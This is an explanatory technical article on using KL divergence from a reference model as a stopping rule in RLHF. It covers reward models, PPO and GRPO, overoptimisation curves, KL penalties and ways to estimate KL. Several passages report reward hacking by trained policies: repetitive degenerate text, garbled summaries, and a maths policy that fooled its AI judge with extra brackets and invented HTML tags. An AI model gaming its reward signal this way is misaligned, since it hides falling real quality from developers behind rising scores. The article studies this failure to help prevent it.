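# KL divergence from a reference model as a stopping rule in reinforcement learning from human or model feedback

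## The reference model and how far training moves from it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, people or another model judge them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more probable. Most developers first use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Reinforcement learning provides scores instead of text to imitate, so the model can drift far from its starting point. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of a model, usually the one they started from, and compare the model in training with this reference model as training goes on. The model in training is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

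The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A KL stopping rule pauses or ends the run when the KL to the reference, measured at intervals, exceeds a limit.

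### The training loop

Each round of training begins with a batch of prompts, such as Reddit posts to summarize. The policy samples a response to each prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A scorer gives each finished response a single number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the next round samples responses from the adjusted policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one of the first papers to apply the method to large language models, used 2 million responses per run in batches of 512 or 1,024, or about 2,000 to 4,000 rounds.

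The scorer in those early systems was a reward model: a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then trained the reward model $r$ with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big),$$

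where $x$ is the post, the $y$'s are the summaries, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen summary's score rises above the other's. Some developers replace the labellers with an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades responses according to written instructions.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy by comparing each response's reward with a prediction from a second network. It makes the response's tokens more probable if the reward was higher than predicted and less probable if it was lower. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change the policy much on any one batch. The clipping range is 0.2 in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Hugging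 Face's *GRPO Trainer* manual credits to Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath*, also clips this ratio but has no second network. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

### Why the score is only a proxy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". The proxy reward is the number that training increases. It differs for several reasons from the gold reward, which is the quality the developer wants.

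Part of the gap comes from the reward model's error. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether other people preferred the edited version and whether the reward model scored it higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against that model can raise its score just by writing longer summaries.

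The labels can also be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and that labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Fitting the reward model better would not have helped, since the policy was already producing the summaries that labellers preferred. Replacing the labellers with an AI judge does not remove the problem, because the judge's grades depend on its instructions and on any errors it makes in applying them.

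Gold reward from people is expensive to collect, so researchers often simulate it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against only the smaller models, and used the large model's score as the gold reward.

Reward hacking occurs when training finds responses that score well because of a flaw in the score. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment, as rated by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and let the policy move freely from the reference model. It continued a passage of fiction with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised a summariser against an early reward model. Given a post whose author wanted to learn gymnastics,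 it began its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The summary went on, and its misspellings and pleas for help also appeared in summaries of unrelated posts, though each summary still conveyed the rough gist of its post. This policy's KL divergence from the reference model was about 250, and by then the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

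### What the reference model was meant to prevent

Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music in 2017 and for dialogue in 2019. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and subtracted a charge from each response's reward for departing from the model they had started with:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

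Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference is penalized. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the KL divergence from the reference. On the Reddit task, $\beta$ was 0.03, and the researchers had scaled the rewards so that the starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 1. The penalty therefore reduced the reward by about 0.2 for a response that was a thousand times more probable under the policy than under the reference.

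The penalty kept the policy's responses varied and within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. That range is limited when the reward model has been trained only on samples from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues also tried widening it by collecting new comparisons during training, which made a difference for summarisation but hardly any for the simpler style tasks. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged the style and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

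Stiennon and colleagues instead used a reference model that had already been fine-tuned on summaries. They gave the same two general reasons for keeping the policy close to it: outputs stay varied, and they stay similar to those the reward model was trained on. Their results also show the benefit of letting the policy move away from the reference. People preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

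Four years later *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) could still describe the motivation for the penalty as "not widely understood", and proposed a Bayesian account in which the reference model is a prior and the reward is evidence. The policy that maximises the penalised reward does have that form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

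Each response's probability is its probability under the reference model, reweighted by its score. On this account, the reference model provides information about which texts are plausible, and a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons has much less of this information.

A penalty discourages drift but does not cap it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during the run to reach a chosen value. Their paper also gives an early argument for being able to stop a run midway. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still pushed the policy towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers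 were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord that would let any labeller halt training. A KL limit could halt training automatically, although it is not obvious that it would have done so here, since the text was still fluent.

### KL divergence of a whole response

For a single prompt $x$, the KL to the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

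and a training run averages this over its prompts. The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. It breaks up into manageable pieces because a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. The term for token $t$ depends only on the text up to $t$, which means that everything after it averages out. What remains is

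$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. This is the chain rule, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the proof in full. Real responses differ in length, in which case the sum goes inside the average, as in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). The decision to end the response has to count as a token as well, a condition that *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) spells out.

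Take one token, with only three candidates. The policy gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

$$0.7 \ln \tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085 \text{ nats}.$$

A response of 200 such tokens has a KL of 17 nats. A typical response is then about 24 million times more probable under the policy than under the reference model ($e^{17}$), even though the most likely token's probability rises only from 50% to 70% at each position. Some logs give the mean per token and others the total per response. For a fixed length, the total is the mean times the number of tokens, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives, so logged values of 0.085 and 17 can describe the same policy.

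*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* considers models whose text a program decodes into actions, such as tool calls. If many wordings decode to the same action, the chain rule also splits the KL of the response into the KL between the trained and reference models' distributions over actions plus the average KL of the wording within each action. In principle, the 17 nats could come entirely from changes in wording, with no change in the distribution over actions.

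The KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses partly for convenience. Training has already generated them, and one pass of the reference model over the same text gives its probabilities; Lambert shows the whole calculation in a few lines of code. The better reason is that reward hacking happens in text that the policy writes. Suppose that in half of its responses the policy behaves exactly like the reference model, and in the other half it produces a phrase that the reward model scores highly and that the reference model would write once in a billion tries. Averaging over the policy's responses gives about 9.7 nats. Swapping the two models, so that the average runs over the reference model's responses, gives 0.7 nats, because the phrase almost never appears in them.

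### Three quantities that logs call KL

Training logs often contain several numbers with "KL" in the name, and a stopping rule that uses the wrong one will not stop training at the intended distance from the reference model.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the KL divergence from the reference model as `objective/kl` for PPO and `kl` for GRPO. It starts at zero if the reference model is a copy of the starting policy. Lambert notes that developers sometimes use a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning as the reference instead. In that case, the KL doesn't measure drift that happened before the checkpoint.

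A different KL compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. Hugging Face logs it as `policy/approxkl_avg` and warns that it is "not the same as" `objective/kl`. It restarts near zero with every batch, so it can stay tiny throughout a run even if the policy ends up far from where it started. For small moves, KL grows with the square of the distance, so a hundred equal steps in one direction would give a KL roughly ten thousand times that of a single step. Real training does not go in a straight line, but Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL to the starting policy grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, even though PPO restrains each one. Some implementations stop updating on a batch when the per-batch KL gets too large, but the run then continues with the next batch. The naming can mislead because twinkle-kit, another training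 library, reports an `approx_kl` between the old and new policies, and its documentation describes the old policy's probabilities as those of the "reference policy".

The remaining quantity is the slight discrepancy that can arise when two programs compute probabilities from the same weights. Developers commonly generate responses with a fast inference program such as vLLM and compute the updates in a separate training program. Swift's *training inference mismatch* page lists metrics for this discrepancy, which can be above zero before training has changed any weights.

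In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models drop the penalty on KL to the reference, including Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and that the Kimi recipe has no reference model at all. He adds that rewards a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, are much less prone than reward models to overoptimisation (training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls). KL can still be measured without the penalty. Lambert shows the log of a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, in which the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was zero and the software still recorded the KL to the reference. A team that wants a KL limit has to keep the reference model available and pass sampled responses through it, even if it doesn't use the penalty.

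## Why the reward curve gives a reason to stop

The proxy reward usually keeps rising after the gold reward has started to fall, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. KL to the reference also rises during training. Researchers who tracked all three found that the gold reward peaks at a fairly consistent KL for a given reward model and training method. This consistency is the main argument for stopping at a KL limit.

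### Proxy reward and the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They plotted each run's proxy reward against the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy and got roughly straight lines.

In their explanation, training shifts the policy's probabilities by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The reward rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$ because the starting policy was not at a maximum of the reward. The KL grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ because it starts at its minimum of zero. The reward gain is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so doubling it takes about four times the KL.

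To see how much of the gain was real, the researchers split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Lambert reproduces one of these plots, in which gains stop carrying over to the second model at about 150,000 training samples. This is only a partial check on the gold reward, because two models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

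### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, first fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. They trained it with PPO and no KL penalty. They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. This method leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

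Under both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $R$ for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the researchers fitted

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. If $\beta$ were zero, both formulas would give a straight line in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, like the one Bai and colleagues found for the proxy. The $\beta$ term puts the gold reward below that line and eventually makes it fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size of reward model, and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More comparison data generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

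Random error in the reward model would not by itself make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for high proxy scores then raises the gold reward half as much as the proxy score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length keeps giving longer responses higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

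One best-of-n example uses the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the proxy picked "A sponge". With n at 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With n at 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that had a higher gold score than the sponge. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

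The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. It was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula was chosen after trying several, and it probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. A simulated gold reward may also behave differently from a human one. The paper warns that reward models may have correlated errors, and its setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

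Later experiments with other judges found the same rise and fall. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. Although the judge was given the correct answer, a policy trained without a penalty learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The policy's true accuracy peaked early while the judge's score rose sharply. A larger policy started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9%. The same model reached 72.9% when a program checked the answers instead.

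The peak comes at different points in different runs, and some runs have none. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used PPO on dialogue data and measured how often an AI judge preferred the policy's responses to those of the supervised model it started from. For Gemma2-2B, this win rate began to fall after about 10,000 steps. For the larger Gemma2-9B, the decline began at about 1,500 steps and the win rate eventually reached zero. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually throughout. Fu, Zhao and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that does not use KL. They subtract a reference response's score from the policy's and pass the difference through a sigmoid, which limits the reward to between 0 and 1. The win rate was still high when this bounded reward levelled off, so they suggest stopping there.

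### The cost of stopping early or late

If the reinforcement learning formula holds, it gives both the location of the peak and the cost of missing it. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1,$$

and the KL at the peak is $d^{*2}$. Substituting back gives a peak gain of $R^* = \beta d^*$. Dividing the gain at any other point by this peak gain, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cancel:

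$$\frac{R}{R^*} = \frac{d}{d^*}\left(1 - \ln\frac{d}{d^*}\right).$$

The share of the peak gain that a run achieves therefore depends only on the ratio of its stopping KL to the KL at the peak. The same derivation for best-of-n gives a peak at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ and a share of $(d/d^*)(2 - d/d^*)$.

| KL at the stop, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain kept, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain kept, best-of-n |
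|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 68% | 53% |
| one quarter | 85% | 75% |
| one half | 95% | 91% |
| double | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 61% | 0% |
| eight times | −11% | −234% |

A negative share means the policy is worse than when training began. A reinforcement learning run stopped at a quarter of the peak KL keeps 85% of the gain, while one stopped at four times the peak keeps 61%. A developer who knows the peak only to within a factor of two or four should therefore aim for a KL below the estimated peak. Overshooting is also quick, because KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reaches the peak KL in a given number of steps will reach four times that KL in only about twice as many.

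This asymmetry holds when the two errors are by the same factor, but it reverses when they are the same number of nats. If the peak is at 40 nats, stopping at 20 keeps 95% of the gain and stopping at 60 keeps 98%. Errors by a factor are the more realistic worry, because the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. Suppose $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, which puts the peak at about 55 nats. A better reward model with the same $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ one-fifth smaller would move the peak to about 245 nats. A limit that suits one reward model can be far too tight or too loose for another, so a developer would want to fit the curve to their own runs.

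The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same reward model. Both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher score. The result was similar with a much larger reward model. If it holds more widely, a team could locate the peak with a smaller policy, but two sizes are weak evidence that it does.

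Collecting new comparisons during training should move the peak further out. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if a developer divided a run into $k$ equal stretches of $d$ and trained a new reward model for each. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances in $d$ add up. The gain is then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

which peaks at $k$ times the original $d^*$, or $k^2$ times the original KL. With one mid-run replacement of the reward model ($k=2$), the peak KL would be four times as high, and a limit set for a single reward model would stop the run much too early. The researchers did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail once the stretches become too short.

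### Whether a KL penalty does the same job

A KL penalty also holds down the KL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that maximising a penalised reward is the Lagrangian form of maximising the reward within a KL limit. In theory, each penalty coefficient therefore corresponds to some limit, and the policy that maximises the penalised reward has the highest proxy reward of any policy within that limit. For a simplified policy that chooses from a short list of responses, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives the exact KL and true reward at each penalty strength. A run that stops partway is not guaranteed to have the highest proxy reward for its KL, because some of that KL may come from changes that added little reward.

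Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment with several penalty coefficients, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward, but their gold reward followed the same curve against KL as in the unpenalised runs. A strong penalty made the KL level off, and the gold reward settled where an unpenalised run would have been at that KL. They therefore described the penalty's effect on the gold reward as equivalent to early stopping. Because the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of all their other runs. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

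At the same KL, the penalised policy had a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward, so the two methods must produce policies that differ in ways that happened not to affect the gold reward. That tie cannot hold for every reward model. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold reward, a higher proxy reward at the same KL would mean a higher gold reward too. With a weaker proxy, the extra proxy reward may come from exploiting the proxy's errors. Penalised runs also take more steps to reach a given KL, which gives the policy more time to learn to exploit those errors.

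Lambert claims in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. He cites no experiment for this, and it conflicts with Gao and colleagues' measurements. A direct test would compare the gold reward of penalised and unpenalised runs at the same KL.

Several recent experiments come close to such a test. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. Both accounts predict this, because a larger penalty would normally also leave the run at a lower final KL.

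Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes to follow instructions and used early stopping with every method. They stopped each run according to its win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1-Nano. That model had also supplied the preferences for training the reward model, so its judgments served as the gold reward. The penalised runs had higher win rates than the unpenalised runs at all three sizes, with 52.8% against 44.2% for the largest model and 27.6% against 21.7% for the middle one. This suggests that the penalty does more than early stopping alone.

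This is evidence that a penalty can do more than early stopping, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not match the runs by KL. They also tried several penalty coefficients and kept the best, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well. The training algorithm may also explain part of the difference from the earlier result. PPO already limits how fast the policy moves away from its recent versions. Gao and colleagues noticed that this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but could not explain why. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the clipping in their algorithm had no effect. An explicit penalty may help more when nothing else limits how fast the policy changes.

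Their summarisation experiment shows that the path of training matters as well as the final KL. They used reference resets, which keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory, if each stage trains to completion, the policy after $i$ stages is the same as one trained with a fixed reference and a penalty $i$ times weaker. In practice, no fixed penalty matched the gold scores that resets achieved. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In a run with resets, a KL limit has to apply to the KL from the original model, not the newest reference.

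Other methods also change the KL at which overoptimisation begins. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) steers the policy towards responses like those the reward model was trained on. With this method, gold reward kept improving at KL values where runs with an ordinary KL penalty, at several coefficients, had already begun to overoptimise. Small differences between such curves may be noise, though. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient and plotted each run's final reward-model score against its KL. The score did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to considerable statistical noise in training.

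A developer who uses a penalty should therefore look for the peak in penalised runs, because a peak from unpenalised runs may not apply. It makes sense to use a stopping rule as well as a penalty, since a penalty slows drift without capping it, and some penalties are too weak even to slow it. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". They reported that the KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted at most about 0.1 points from the reward. On their scale, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another has a 52.5% chance of being preferred.

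Neither a KL penalty nor a KL limit corrects the reward model. Both keep the policy closer to the reference model, but the policy is still optimised for a flawed proxy, as the 2026 paper on robust regret optimisation points out.

### Why best-of-n needs a different limit

Best-of-n is a convenient way to test a reward model, because it needs no training and its KL follows from a formula. Rank all the responses the policy might write to a prompt by their proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given response. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL is the average log of the ratio between these densities:

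$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. It assumes that no two samples are identical. The actual KL can be lower when the policy produces the same sample more than once, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents the formula as an upper bound.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Best-of-n only picks among responses that the starting policy wrote, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the previous step's policy, and some of the changes add KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Best-of-n would need more than $10^{43}$ samples per prompt to reach 100 nats, and a limit of 50 nats would never stop it in practice. A limit set where the gold reward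 peaks under best-of-n could end a reinforcement learning run when that reward had barely begun to rise.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise, and added that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter behaviour at low KL. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) similarly found large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect.

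Proxy reward is a better basis than KL for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike than when they plotted it against KL. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to match best-of-n, and it then peaked at a higher gold reward. A best-of-n test can therefore give a rough idea of the proxy reward at which a reward model stops being reliable, but the KL limit for a training run has to come from reinforcement learning runs.

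## Measuring KL during a run

A training program can sample only some of the policy's possible responses, so a stopping rule has to use an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. Estimates for the same policy can differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on how the program combines the token probabilities from the policy and the reference model.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

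Let $r$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r.$$

All three estimators need samples from the current policy. They estimate what papers often call the reverse KL, a term Hu (2025) explains in a blog post about them.

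$k_1$ is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is exactly the KL. It is negative whenever the sampled token is more probable under the reference model than under the policy. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average is not exactly the KL. $k_3$ adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$, which leaves the average unchanged because $r$ averages 1 over the policy's samples. $k_3$ is also never negative, because $\log r$ is never larger than $r - 1$.

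The three-candidate token from earlier, with policy probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gives these values in nats:

| Sampled token | Frequency | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Second | 20% | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Third | 10% | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average | | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
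| Standard deviation | | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

$k_3$ has the right average and about a fifth of the noise of $k_1$. Schulman found the same advantage when he estimated the KL between two normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_3$. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the KL, and $k_2$ was 25% too high on average. He concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better than $k_2$.

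The advantage over $k_1$ disappears as the policy drifts further from the reference model. For two normal distributions with equal variance and a KL of $K$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2K}$ for $k_1$ and $\sqrt{e^{2K} - 1 - 2K}$ for $k_3$, and the average of $k_2$ is $K + K^2/2$.

| True KL | Standard deviation of $k_1$ | Standard deviation of $k_3$ | Average of $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
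| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 22,000 | 60 |

$k_3$ works well at the KL of a single token, which is usually a few hundredths of a nat, but is useless at the KL of a whole response, which can be 10 nats or more. The program should therefore compute $k_3$ for each token and add up the results. The sum still equals the KL of the response on average.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that $k_3$ can vary much more than $k_1$ when applied to whole-response ratios. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The true KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ gave 6.76 ± 0.16 and $k_3$ gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The paper attributes the low $k_3$ average to numerical instability. The wide spread in $k_3$ came from occasional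 negative reviews, which were far more probable under the reference model.

Even for single tokens, $k_3$ is unreliable when training has almost eliminated a token. Suppose the reference model splits its probability equally between two tokens and the policy now gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The true KL is 0.69 nats, but $k_3$ is 0.19 for the common token and 493 for the rare one, which is sampled once in 1,000 times on average. A stopping rule that uses $k_3$ would usually underestimate the drift at that position, but a single sample of the rare token would add almost 2 nats to the mean of a 256-response batch. By comparison, $k_1$ is 0.69 for the common token and −6.2 for the rare one.

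*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an unbiased estimator of KL can still give a biased gradient when used as a loss term, as $k_3$ does in GRPO. A stopping rule avoids this problem because it needs only the estimate's value.

### The exact sum at each position

The policy computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. A program can use all of them and calculate the exact KL at each position:

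$$\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The exact sum calculates the KL over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled response, then adds the positions together. The result is still an estimate because the response is sampled, but each position's term doesn't depend on which token the policy picked there. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased, is never negative and has a variance no higher than that of $k_1$. In their film-review experiment, the spread fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so the exact sum needed about half as many responses for the same precision.

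They also show that the calculation does not change the order of the total running time, since generating the text already involves the whole vocabulary. A training program that keeps only the sampled token's probability would need different software. For a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 150,000, the program has to process 75 million probabilities from each model instead of 500. It does not need to store them all, because it can discard the probabilities at each position after computing that position's sum.

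The exact sum is the best choice for a stopping rule if there is enough compute for it. Otherwise, $k_1$, added over each response and averaged over enough responses, is safer than $k_3$ because a token that the policy has nearly eliminated can't suddenly dominate the mean. $k_3$ is still worth logging because the two averages agree on correctly sampled text, apart from noise, so a persistent gap is a sign of a measurement error.

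### Nats per token and nats per response

A policy whose KL from the reference model averages 0.02 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats on a 500-token response and 100 nats on a 5,000-token response. A limit of 0.05 nats per token is equivalent to a limit of 25 nats per response when responses are 500 tokens long. If the policy then learns to write 5,000-token responses at 0.02 nats per token, only the per-response limit stops the run.

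Longer responses can also keep KL under a per-token limit even when the policy has drifted. Suppose a 500-token response has a KL of 30 nats, or 0.06 per token, which is over the limit. If the policy then adds 500 tokens of boilerplate that it and the reference model predict equally well, the total is still 30 nats, but the average falls to 0.03, which is under the limit.

The two ways to average KL per token can also give different results. For example, one response might have 100 tokens and a KL estimate of 10 nats, and another 900 tokens and an estimate of 9 nats. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.055 nats per token. Dividing the total KL by the total number of tokens gives 0.019.

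A stopping rule based on the gold-reward curves of Gao and colleagues needs KL in nats per response, because those curves use the KL of the whole response. Per-token KL and mean response length are also useful, since they show whether a rise in total KL comes from larger changes at each token or from longer responses.

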